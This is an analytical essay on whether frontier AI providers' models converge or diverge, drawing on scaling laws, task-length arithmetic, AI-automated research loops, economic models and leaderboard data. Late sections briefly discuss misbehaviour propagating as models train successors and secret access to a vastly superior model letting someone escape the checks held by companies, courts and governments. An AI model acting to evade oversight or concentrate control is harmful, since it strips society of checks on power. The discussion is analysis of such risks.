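E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. The rest is reducible error, and α determines how quickly it falls as compute grows. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) takes E as 1.7, a as 1,070 and α as 0.155 from earlier research, with C measured in arithmetic operations.

Suppose that a leader always has k times as much compute as its rival. If C is the rival's compute, the leader's advantage in loss is:

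a × C^(−α) × (1 − k^(−α))

The part in brackets stays the same, but the part before it shrinks as C grows. For illustration, suppose α is 0.15, the leader has four times the rival's compute, and reducible error is measured in units that put the rival's at 1 to start with. The leader's reducible error is then 0.81, and the gap is 0.19. Once both firms' compute has grown a hundredfold, the rival's error is 0.50 and the leader's is 0.41. The gap has halved to 0.09, though the leader still has to pay for four times as much compute as the rival.

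Gundlach and colleagues go further, expecting the gap to shrink eventually even if the leader's spending grows much faster than the rival's. They imagine a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every new model and a leader that starts with the same budget but increases it 3.57-fold each year. Each year, cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each computation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows almost fourfold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold.

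With these figures, the leader's advantage in loss grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the leader spends about $340 million on a model and the other spends $1,000, but the leader's advantage is less than half its peak. The timing depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

They attribute the flattening to the limited number of skills needed to predict human text. Small models learn the common skills, and larger models add ones that are needed less and less often. As the loss gap narrows, the models become harder to tell apart. An ideal observer could distinguish two models by comparing how well they predict ordinary text. Their formula implies that, with a 5 percent risk of error, the number of tokens this observer needs is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. A gap of 0.1 takes about 27 tokens to detect,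 and a gap of 0.01 takes about 265. Human readers would probably need many more.

Customers could see convergence sooner than rival developers do, because a customer only has to run a good model, not train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from falling prices that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year, until it can run the best model available. In early data, they found that models costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models on the MMLU-Pro test. When they instead grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

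### Equal scores, equal strengths and a constant lag

"Convergence" can mean that models get equal scores, that they are good and bad at the same things, or that followers stay a fixed time behind the leader. People often conflate these claims, but each needs different evidence.

There has been good evidence for years that the leading models score similarly. Korinek and Vipra looked at a leaderboard in November 2024 on which users judged pairs of answers to real requests. OpenAI's model led Google's by 37 points, which meant that it would win about 55 percent of the time against Google's model and about 58 percent against Anthropic's, which was in fourth place. They described the leading models as close substitutes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found eight frontier models within 2.9 percentage points of one another on how people perceived the fidelity of their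 responses. Automated benchmarks still separated the eight, so models can seem alike to users before their benchmark scores converge.

Models with similar scores can have different strengths. A 55 percent win rate could mean that two models are almost equally good at everything, or that one wins every request on the subjects that make up 55 percent of the traffic and loses all the others. In the second case, a programmer and a lawyer might each have only one suitable supplier, and both suppliers could charge more than marginal cost. In May 2026 Palihapitiya called the models at the top of a leaderboard "almost indistinguishable", according to StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*. Anthropic made two of the three he named, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, so the similarity between those two isn't evidence that competing providers' models are alike.

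A rival's lag can stay constant even as the gap in loss shrinks. In the example with fourfold compute, the rival reaches every level that the leader reaches, but later. If both firms' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as the leader's does in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, the rival is always about six months behind. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) say in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that open-weight developers often match expensive closed models in less than a year. A hospital that only needs a model to summarise records can accept such a delay, but a security team whose attackers have the latest model may not be able to.

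### Catching up while the frontier moves

A follower can gain on the leader while both keep improving. In the fourfold example, both firms' reducible error halved and the gap between them narrowed. Followers can also learn the leader's methods, so they may catch up even if the curve isn't flattening.

Suppose that the leader's fourfold advantage comes from having twice as many chips and a secret method that makes each chip twice as productive. If the method leaks, the advantage falls to twofold, and the gap drops from 19 percent of the rival's reducible error to about 10 percent, even if neither firm slows down. Sernau thought such leaks were unavoidable, since Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took their knowledge with them. According to streetsignal's *Run, Don't Walk*, Palihapitiya argued in 2026 that no "meaningful sustained advantage" remains once a provider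 publishes a model's performance. His claim is about how fast rivals can copy, and it could be true even if additional compute were as valuable as ever.

Secrecy can slow this process. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies may keep data and methods to themselves, or develop improvements that work only with their own chips and software. In their mathematics, a follower still catches up in the long run on any measure with a maximum, provided that shared progress never stops completely. That could take a very long time, though, and a provider only needs its lead to last until it has recovered the cost of the model.

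### How small errors add up

The scaling argument also assumes that what matters to customers is the absolute gap in error, which may not be true for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, every step has to succeed, and failures are independent. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the whole task about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.5 percent per step, it will complete the task about 61 percent of the time. The half-point difference would be hard to notice in a single answer, but over 100 steps it separates a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds.

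The effect is larger still for a model that is "95 percent as good". If the better model gets 99.5 percent of steps right and the cheaper one gets 95 percent as many right, the better model finishes a 20-step task about 90 percent of the time and the cheaper one about 32 percent.

Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three authors of the earlier MIT paper, took up this problem a year later. If ε is the chance of an error at each step, the longest task that a model completes with probability q has about this many steps:

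n ≈ −ln(q)/ε

Halving the error therefore doubles the length of the task, which can reverse the conclusion of the fourfold example. Suppose each firm's error per step is proportional to its reducible error, and the rival starts at 1 percent.

| | Rival | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error per step at the start | 1.00% | 0.81% | 0.19 points |
| Error per step after hundredfold growth | 0.50% | 0.41% | 0.09 points |
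| Steps completed half the time, at the start | 69 | 85 | 16 |
| Steps completed half the time, after hundredfold growth | 138 | 170 | 32 |

The firms, their compute and the scaling curve are the same in every row. The gap in error halves, while the gap in task length doubles. The leader can always handle tasks 23 percent longer than its rival can. If the leader's compute advantage keeps growing, this percentage grows too. In the example with the $1,000 developer, the leader can complete tasks about twice as long when the gap in loss peaks, and about seven times as long after ten years, when that gap has more than halved.

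The flat curve can also protect the leader. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about 90 times as much training compute to halve its error. A follower with twice the leader's error may score close to the leader on a test, but it would need that increase to match the leader's reliability by adding compute alone.

More generally, they show that any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, eventually converges, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. A measure with no upper limit converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If compute rose from 10^24 to 10^48 operations, log log C would increase by only about 0.7. Task length grows far faster, so its gap does not close.

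The right measure depends on what the customer needs. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be correct at each check. Success can't exceed 100 percent, so that engineer will have less and less reason to pay for the best model. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will keep benefiting from better models.

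In chess, the value of a stronger program depends on its use. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program adds nothing for someone who just wants an unbeatable opponent, but it still helps someone entering a tournament against other programs. Fogelson and colleagues note that rewards in some markets depend on rank, as when a government gives a contract to whichever model performs best. In those markets, even a tiny lead can be worth a great deal.

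The calculation for 100 independent steps probably exaggerates the difference between the models on tasks where a model can find and correct its own mistakes. If checking catches nine errors in ten, the models' success rates over 100 steps rise from 37 and 61 percent to about 90 and 95 percent, and the cheaper model might be good enough. Over 1,000 steps, however, the rates fall back to 37 and 61 percent. The objection is therefore strongest if customers respond to better models by giving them longer tasks, and much weaker if their tasks stay the same length.

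Averages can also hide rare but important skills, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that one token in 10,000 requires arithmetic, and that learning arithmetic reduces a model's penalty on each of those tokens by 3. Its average loss falls by only 0.0003. An accountant using the model would notice the improvement immediately, but the ideal observer would need almost 9,000 tokens of ordinary text to detect it.

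### New training methods

The formula with E, a and α describes one way of training a model, on one kind of data. Gundlach and colleagues base their case on models trained to predict human text, and say they are uncertain about other methods. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when it solves a problem, and it can learn skills that are rare or absent in human writing. Developers can also use models to generate new training data. Either method could start a new curve of improvement before the old one has flattened.

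If the gap in error on the old curve has shrunk to 0.02 and the leader then finds a method that lowers its error by another 0.10, the gap grows to 0.12. It shrinks when the rival adopts the method, but widens again if the leader has found another by then. Each curve can therefore flatten as the theory predicts without the two firms ever converging.

Not every new method would have this effect. Providers also improve answers by having a model use more compute to reason before it replies. Gundlach and colleagues cite a hypothesis that this compute can substitute for training compute, in which case it brings the same diminishing returns. Fogelson and colleagues report that extra reasoning has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on the task-length measure used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They also cite research suggesting that many algorithmic improvements help more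 when a developer has more compute. Such improvements would favour the leader even after every developer had learned them, and could delay convergence on tests with a maximum score without preventing it.

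## The case for divergence through AI-assisted research

In 2023 Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion, and its pitch deck described a future model, Claude-Next, that would cost $1 billion to develop and be ten times more powerful than any existing model. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting on the deck, quotes Anthropic's forecast that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

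Anthropic also called Claude-Next an "algorithm for AI self-teaching", and the case for divergence is based on that idea. If a provider's models help to build its next model, the provider with the best model should get the best successor. The forecast is weaker than this, because it refers to "companies" in the plural and would also come true if a few leaders stayed level with one another and left everyone else behind. Anthropic also had a financial interest in making the forecast, since it was raising money. It is too early to judge the forecast because the cycles after 2026 have barely begun.

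In the research feedback loop, a provider's models speed up the research, coding and data work behind its next model. Many writers call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out that some of them mean any feedback, while others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate, or research without humans. A lead can also reinforce itself through revenue that buys more compute or through data from users, but those loops would exist even if people did all the research. The research loop matters for market structure if it lets the provider with the better model widen its lead.

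### Round the loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the loop from inside the company. Engineers there once copied short pieces of code from a chatbot. Now they give Claude a goal, and it writes the code, runs it and hands hours of work to other copies of itself. Another copy checks each proposed change for bugs before it goes in. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot site.

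The models also run experiments. With every release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing all the original checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open research problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

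Once the new model is ready, it takes over these jobs from the old one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, stress that a provider can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, but must wait years for factories before it can use a better chip design.

The slowest step limits the speed of the whole research loop. Suppose that models do 80 percent of the work ten times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if the models worked instantly, it would go only five times as fast. Anthropic already faces this limit because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Chan and colleagues add that a large training run can take three months or more, however skilled the researchers are.

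### How models label and grade training data

Developers used to rely on contractors to show a chatbot what a good answer looks like, either by writing example answers or by marking the better of two. This work is slow and expensive, and people may struggle to do it well once a model knows more than they do.

A model can do much of this work instead. In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, the model drafts answers, criticises them against a list of written principles and rewrites them. Developers then train it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace the contractor's marks in reinforcement learning. Models also write new training examples. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, one of its researchers described how the previous model had helped generate data for the new one, according to Transformer's *When AI starts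 writing itself*.

For mathematics and code, a program can check a model's answers, so a developer may not need a person or another model to judge them. The model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from which ones succeed. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that providers now compete more to build the best virtual environments for this training than to collect the most data. If so, owning a search engine or a social network helps less than it did, and having a model that can help write the environments helps more.

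When a model learns from its own answers, errors can enter the training data through the program that checks them. Suppose the checker passes every correct answer and 2 percent of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts, 1,000 attempts produce 100 correct passes and 18 wrong ones, so about 15 percent of the examples it learns from are wrong. With the same checker and a harder problem that the model solves only 1 percent of the time, 1,000 attempts produce 10 correct passes and about 20 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the examples are wrong.

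This hurts the leader most, since it is working on the hardest problems and has no stronger model to learn from. A follower can train its model on answers from the leader's stronger one, a practice called distillation.

Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three independent graders are each right 90 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 97 percent of the time. Three copies of one model that all make the same mistakes are still right only 90 percent of the time. A model may also favour answers from its own family. Anthropic had Claude judge whether another Claude model or a human researcher had suggested the better next step in a project. At 129 moments where the human had gone off course, the judge chose the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments where the human had chosen well, it chose the models' suggestions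 only about 20 percent of the time. So the judge was not simply favouring Claude models, though both sets of moments were picked with hindsight.

Mistakes that go undetected in grading can pass from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic worries that rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more frequent as models build their successors. A provider that lets its models grade one another with little human checking may therefore progress fastest for a while and then have to redo earlier work.

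### When does a lead grow?

A simple model with two providers shows how strong the loop has to be. It is only an illustration, with assumed numbers. Let A be the level of a provider's software, meaning its algorithms, data and code. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. A grows at the rate:

g = k × A^b

Here k stands for everything else that research needs, such as chips and staff, and is the same for both providers. The exponent b measures the net strength of the feedback. If b is 0.2, doubling A makes research about 15 percent faster. If b is zero, better software doesn't change the pace. If b is negative, research slows as A grows, because the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the help from better models.

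Let D be the natural logarithm of the leader's A divided by the follower's, so that D is 0.69 when the leader's software is twice as good. The follower has weaker software to do research with. When the gap is small, this makes its growth rate lower than the leader's by about b × g × D. Against this work spillovers, all the routes by which a leader's progress also helps its rivals, such as published papers, departing staff and distillation. Suppose they remove the gap at a rate of σ a year. Then:

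yearly change in D ≈ (b × g − σ) × D

The lead widens only if b × g is greater than σ.

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, or roughly sixfold a year, which corresponds to a g of 1.79. If spillovers alone would halve the gap in a year, σ is 0.69. With b at 0.2, b × g is 0.36, which is less than σ, so the gap still halves in about two years. If g doubles, b × g rises to 0.72 and the gap widens, but only by 2 or 3 percent a year.

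| Growth in software | b | Gap lost to spillovers in a year | What happens to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 0.2 | Half | Halves in about 2 years |
| 36-fold a year | 0.2 | Half | Widens by 2 to 3 percent a year |
| Sixfold a year | 0.2 | A quarter | Doubles in about 10 years |
| Sixfold a year | 0.39 | Half | Stays almost the same |
| 36-fold a year | 0.39 | Half | Doubles in about a year |

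Each row uses a constant growth rate, but in the formula growth speeds up as A rises if k is constant and b is positive. Starting from the first row's values, software would have to improve about 27-fold before b × g overtook σ. That would take around 16 months, and the gap would shrink by only a quarter before it began to widen. A gap that is narrowing today could therefore widen later. The formula can't hold for long, though, because it would make A infinite within three years.

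The value of 0.39 in the table comes from Chan and colleagues, who considered what would happen if AI did all of the research. They averaged estimates from three areas of AI and found that a 1 percent increase in research effort raised the speed of progress by 1.40 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in software made further progress 1.01 percent harder. The difference, 0.39, multiplied by 1.79 gives 0.70, just above the threshold of 0.69. The closeness is a coincidence, since the σ in the example is assumed, but it means that plausible values could put the result on either side of the threshold. For two of the three areas, the range of likely values includes a negative b.

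Full automation is also a demanding assumption. Suppose that doubling A multiplies effective research effort by 2^s, where s is 1 under full automation and 0 if people do everything. Then b is 1.40 × s − 1.01, which turns positive only when s passes 0.72 and reaches 0.2 at 0.86. Until models supply most of the research effort, the leader would be at a disadvantage on these figures, because it has already used up the easier ideas and the follower hasn't. Consistent with this, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve more in the capabilities where they lag, and offers diminishing returns as one possible reason.

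### A constant lag with a growing gap

If the follower in this model gets no spillovers, it stays the same number of months behind the leader, because it has the same k and b and so retraces the leader's path. But, as with any constant lag, the gap in software grows when progress speeds up. A six-month lag means a 2.4-fold gap when software improves sixfold a year, and a sixfold gap once the pace has doubled.

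Spillovers then shorten the lag, whatever the value of b. If σ is 0.69, the lag halves every year, even while the capability gap is widening. Feedback that every provider shares can therefore produce divergence in capability, but a rival falls further behind in time only if the leader also has something the rival lacks.

More compute would be enough to sustain a lead in software. Suppose the follower's k is 20 percent lower than the leader's, growth stays at the sixfold pace and half the gap still leaks away each year. The leader's software then settles at 1.7 times as good as the follower's if b is zero, and 2.3 times as good if b is 0.2. The loop is too weak to make the lead grow without limit, but it increases the software lead that the same compute advantage produces.

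*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar model to two rival countries. In its scenario, spillovers close 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month, which would remove about 72 percent of it in a year. They also supply 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. These figures are assumptions, not measurements. If they applied to providers, b × g would have to be nearly twice as large as in the example above before a lead could grow. But Gan also finds that copying brings a follower close to the leader without taking it past, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. A follower that starts six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely.

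### Do leaders try harder?

The analysis so far has assumed that both providers put in a fixed effort. In practice, companies choose how much to spend, and economists have long asked whether the leader or the follower has more reason to spend. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) found in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* that a race between two firms tends to move towards the situation where their combined payoff is higher.

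For example, suppose that a leader earns $30 billion a year and its rival $2 billion, but that they would earn only $10 billion each if the rival caught up, because they would then compete on price. The leader would lose $20 billion a year, while the rival would gain only $8 billion, so the leader will spend more and its lead will tend to grow. Now suppose that they would each earn $25 billion if the rival caught up, because their models suit different customers. The leader would lose only $5 billion and the rival would gain $23 billion, so the rival will spend more.

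The forecasts of divergence and convergence are linked by the leading provider's incentives. If near-identical models would lead to a price war, nearly all the profit comes from being ahead, so the leader has a strong incentive to prevent convergence. That incentive is weaker if providers with similar models could all earn good profits.

Effort also costs money, which can reverse the result. Firms tend towards situations where they can ease off, such as when one of them has clearly won. Budd and colleagues found cases where the laggard works harder than the leader even though every other influence favours the leader. Each firm's effort depends on what it expects of the other, and those efforts can make the expectations come true.

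Another branch of the theory starts from the learning curve, the tendency of a firm's costs to fall as it gains experience. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, studied two firms that sell different products to one buyer after another, with each sale lowering the seller's costs. They defined "increasing dominance" to mean that the leader is more likely than its rival to win the next sale. This holds if the firms care very little about the future, or almost as much about it as about the present, but Cabral and Riordan also constructed examples in which it fails.

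In the stronger version of the result, a longer lead also makes the next win more likely. The learning curve then leaves the firms worse off, although society benefits. If a firm can save its fixed costs by leaving the market, the leader may also cut prices to push its rival out. An AI provider learns from research as well as from sales, so the theory fits only loosely, but it suggests that a self-reinforcing lead could coincide with years of heavy losses.

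Firms can also learn from their rivals' experience, which reduces a leader's cost advantage but need not eliminate it. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of experience, and a firm learned three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one that another firm made. If a leader has made 200 million chips and its only rival 100 million, the rival's costs would be 25 percent higher without spillovers. If each firm also learns a third as much from the other's chips as from its own, the difference falls to 11 percent.

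The choice of research direction can matter as much as the amount of effort. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000) models two firms with equal research budgets that must each choose between two approaches. If they choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the lead stays the same, which suits the leader. The laggard can catch up only by choosing the other approach, even if it is slightly less promising. If the leader's approach succeeds 50 percent of the time and the laggard's 45 percent, the lead grows by a step in 27.5 percent of rounds and shrinks by a step in 22.5 percent. The gap slowly widens even though both firms spend the same amount.

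Cabral proved this only for approaches that are almost equally good. If one is clearly better, both firms choose it. The result also depends on having only two competitors. Cabral compares the leader to a yacht that covers its rival by copying each of its turns. This is simple against one boat and much harder against several. With at least three strong providers, plus the open-weight developers, the AI industry looks more like a race with several boats.

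### How control could concentrate

People who expect one provider to pull far ahead can accept most of this. They argue that fully automating AI research would strengthen the feedback loop, weaken spillovers and let compute do the work of researchers, all at about the same time.

Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how many automated researchers a provider could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million human researchers, whereas the leading companies employ a few thousand. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that models are as good as top experts and cost no more to run than today's. It also assumes that the provider uses all its chips for research,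 which would mean giving up revenue from customers.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if b were 0.39, and compute and data did not limit research, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. A rival still six months behind at that point would be missing about two years of progress at today's pace (not five, because research would have reached the tenfold pace only at the end of those six months). Many customers would hardly regard its model as a substitute.

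Spillovers could shrink at the same time. Selling access to a model exposes it to distillation, and researchers who leave take secrets with them. In 2025 most of the researchers who spoke to the publication Transformer thought companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones, because investors reward a visible lead. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expected this to change once internal models did most of the research. A provider would then gain more from keeping its best model to itself. It would also need fewer people, so fewer could take its methods to a competitor or object to how it used them.

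Chan and colleagues worry about more than the market. Companies, courts, governments and armies keep one another in check only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. Someone with secret access to a far better model might escape those checks, whether or not the model's developer dominated sales.

Much of this depends on whether software progress can accelerate without more chips. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) count progress as accelerating if doubling all the research effort to date more than doubles the quality of the result. They put the chance that software alone meets this test at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for robots that build chip factories. But the two hardware feedback loops run largely through chip companies, which sell to anyone who can pay,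 so they could speed up the whole industry without favouring its leader. The software loop is the easiest for a provider to keep private, but its strength is the least certain of the three.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, obtained more dramatic results by combining the loops. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating other sectors by 5 percent led to unlimited growth within six years. This result, too, is about the whole economy and doesn't show which company would win. METR lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data or compute and progress that helps only with research itself, but it doesn't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

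### Every provider runs the same loop

Anthropic has published the most detail about its loop, but other companies have one too. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google as saying that almost all its work involving code, technical design or research ideas does. In February the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that America's major labs would automate large parts of their research, with effective workforces in the hundreds of thousands within a few years. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher there used almost no coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August.

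In the two-provider model, a shared loop speeds up every provider and leaves their order unchanged. The leader may benefit even less than it does in the model, because a provider that sells its best coding model also sells it to its rivals' employees. If the follower can do its research with the leader's coding model, both have the same A in the growth formula, so the term b × g × D disappears, only the spillovers remain, and the gap shrinks. A provider therefore gains a lasting advantage from its best research tools only if it keeps them to itself and gives up the revenue from selling them.

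A leader that also has more chips can argue that its loop differs from its rivals'. It may run ten times as many automated researchers as another provider, even if both use equally good models. But then its lead comes mainly from compute, which a rival with enough money can also buy. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei drew a similar distinction in August, agreeing that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much compute, but saying he thought this very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist.

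Anthropic no longer writes as though a leading lab were beyond its rivals' reach. In *When AI builds itself*, it concludes that if a single lab paused its research to make its models safer, the pause "would change who the front-runner is". That could happen only if at least one rival were close enough to take the lead.

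## How far apart the providers are

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the clear leader in September 2023. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed its original version, according to Korinek and Vipra. As of July 2026, GPT-4 still held the record for the longest run at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Since that run ended, first place on the index has changed hands within months and sometimes within weeks.

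### The ranking in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds the index (ECI for short) from the results of many tests. Developers run different tests on different models, and old tests become too easy, so raw scores from different years are hard to compare. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general ability to its expected score, then uses the curves to put all models on one scale. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR.

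In May 2026 four companies were within four points of each other on Epoch AI's index: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. In June Claude Fable 5 reached 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, and became the first Anthropic model to lead the index since June 2024, according to ProPakistani. OpenAI then regained the lead with GPT-6 Astra. By October 23 Claude Opus 5.5 had tied it at 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was at 166, nine points above the Gemini model of early September. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards.

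Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests, ranks the same two companies highest. On its Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 is first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon.

If five ECI points still correspond to a doubling of task length, Google's three-point deficit in October meant that the leading models could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as Google's could. But the rankings are uncertain. In May Epoch gave a likely range of 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 151 to 164 for Muse Spark, so even the first company's lead over the fourth was not firmly established. Some of this uncertainty may affect all models alike, in which case the order is more reliable than the ranges suggest. Epoch also re-estimates the whole index as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6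 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but by late October their scores were 169 and 166.

A leader's advantage can also come partly from spending more on each answer. O'Shei notes in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026) that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to score 65 on the Intelligence Index. It generated almost four times as many tokens as the median model. A buyer with a fixed budget per task might well rank the models differently.

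### Competition on a leaderboard

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen ask separately whether developers' models are converging in overall performance and whether they are converging in their particular strengths.

In their theory, each developer divides its spending among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. A production function turns the spending into capability. Developers can have different production functions, since one may have better data for coding and another for conversation. Users then compare models in pairs, and developer i tries to maximise:

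average over rivals j of Σₖ wₖ × σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ), minus the cost of its total spending

Here θᵢₖ is the developer's level in capability k, and wₖ is that capability's weight in the leaderboard. The function σ turns a difference in level into a probability of winning the comparison.

If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same model. If their production functions differ enough, they can specialise. Raman and colleagues give an example with two developers and two capabilities, in which each developer is four times as productive as its rival in one capability. Each spends only on its strength, because the next dollar there still raises its win rate twice as much as a first dollar spent on its weakness. Each developer wins two thirds of the comparisons in its strong capability and one third in the other, so both have an overall win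 rate of 50 percent even though their models have different strengths.

Developers with different production functions can still build similar models. In another of their examples, two developers with very different technologies end up with almost the same mix of capabilities because both follow the same leaderboard.

There may also be no equilibrium. Suppose users almost always pick the better model, even if its lead is slim. Two evenly matched developers then both gain by spending slightly more. If one gives up, it soon gains by leapfrogging the other. Raman and colleagues prove that, in a simple version with two developers, no fixed pair of spending plans is stable.

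They then ask when followers catch up. Let g be a developer's distance from the best model in one capability, and Δθ its improvement in the next period. Their catch-up condition is:

Σ g × Δθ ≥ β × Σ g²

The sums run over all developers and capabilities, and β is a positive number. Developers satisfy the condition if they improve enough where they are furthest behind. With a single gap, the condition holds if the follower improves by at least a fraction β of that gap.

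This isn't enough for convergence, because the leader improves too. If a follower trails by 40 points and gains half of the gap with each release, while the leader gains 10 points each time, the gap falls to 30, then to 25, and levels off at 20. It disappears only if the leader's gains shrink towards zero. The proof therefore also assumes that returns diminish until an extra dollar buys almost no improvement, for any developer in any capability. The theory also assumes that each developer maximises only its current win rate, which leaves out a leader's incentive to spend more now to avoid a price war later.

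### What happened on LM Arena

To see whether real developers follow this pattern, Raman and colleagues used LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 percent of comparisons. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They analysed eight categories of request, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

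They examined 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its best model. After adjusting for each developer's usual progress in a category and for general progress that quarter, they found a catch-up coefficient of 0.48. This means that for every additional 10 points by which the old model trailed its best rival in a category, the new model typically improved by an additional 4.8 points there. Ten of the 12 developers showed this pattern, and it was stronger in 2026 than in 2025.

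Chance can produce a similar pattern. If voters happened to underrate the old model at mathematics, both its gap and its successor's improvement would look too large. To estimate this effect, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each half. Chance alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, much too small to explain the 0.48. They also found that developers' catching up depended on their own weakness in a category. They found no sign that a stronger rival, by itself, was associated with a better new model.

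The coefficient shows where developers improve most, but a developer with a high coefficient could still fall further behind overall, so the ratings themselves also matter. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage fell by 53 percent over the 10th-ranked model, 61 percent over the 20th, and 66 percent over the 50th. One company can fill several of those places with versions of the same model, so the number of developers near the top is more informative. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points rose 1.4-fold.

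The developers' models still had different strengths. After removing each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty from the ratings, Raman and colleagues found that pairs of developers were hardly more alike than in randomly shuffled data. Google and Meta were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations but relatively poor at coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively good at following instructions and handling longer requests. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. There is good evidence that developers specialise, but weaker evidence that this will last, because most of the other combinations fluctuated and the differences as a whole first grew and then shrank.

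Customers also spread across more developers. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers by tokens rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Models within 150 points of the leader on LM Arena handled 70 percent of the tokens. At 150 points, people prefer the leader about 70 percent of the time, so a model can be noticeably worse than the best one and still be widely used. Business spending is far more concentrated, with an effective number of sellers of about 2.5 on Menlo Ventures' estimate.

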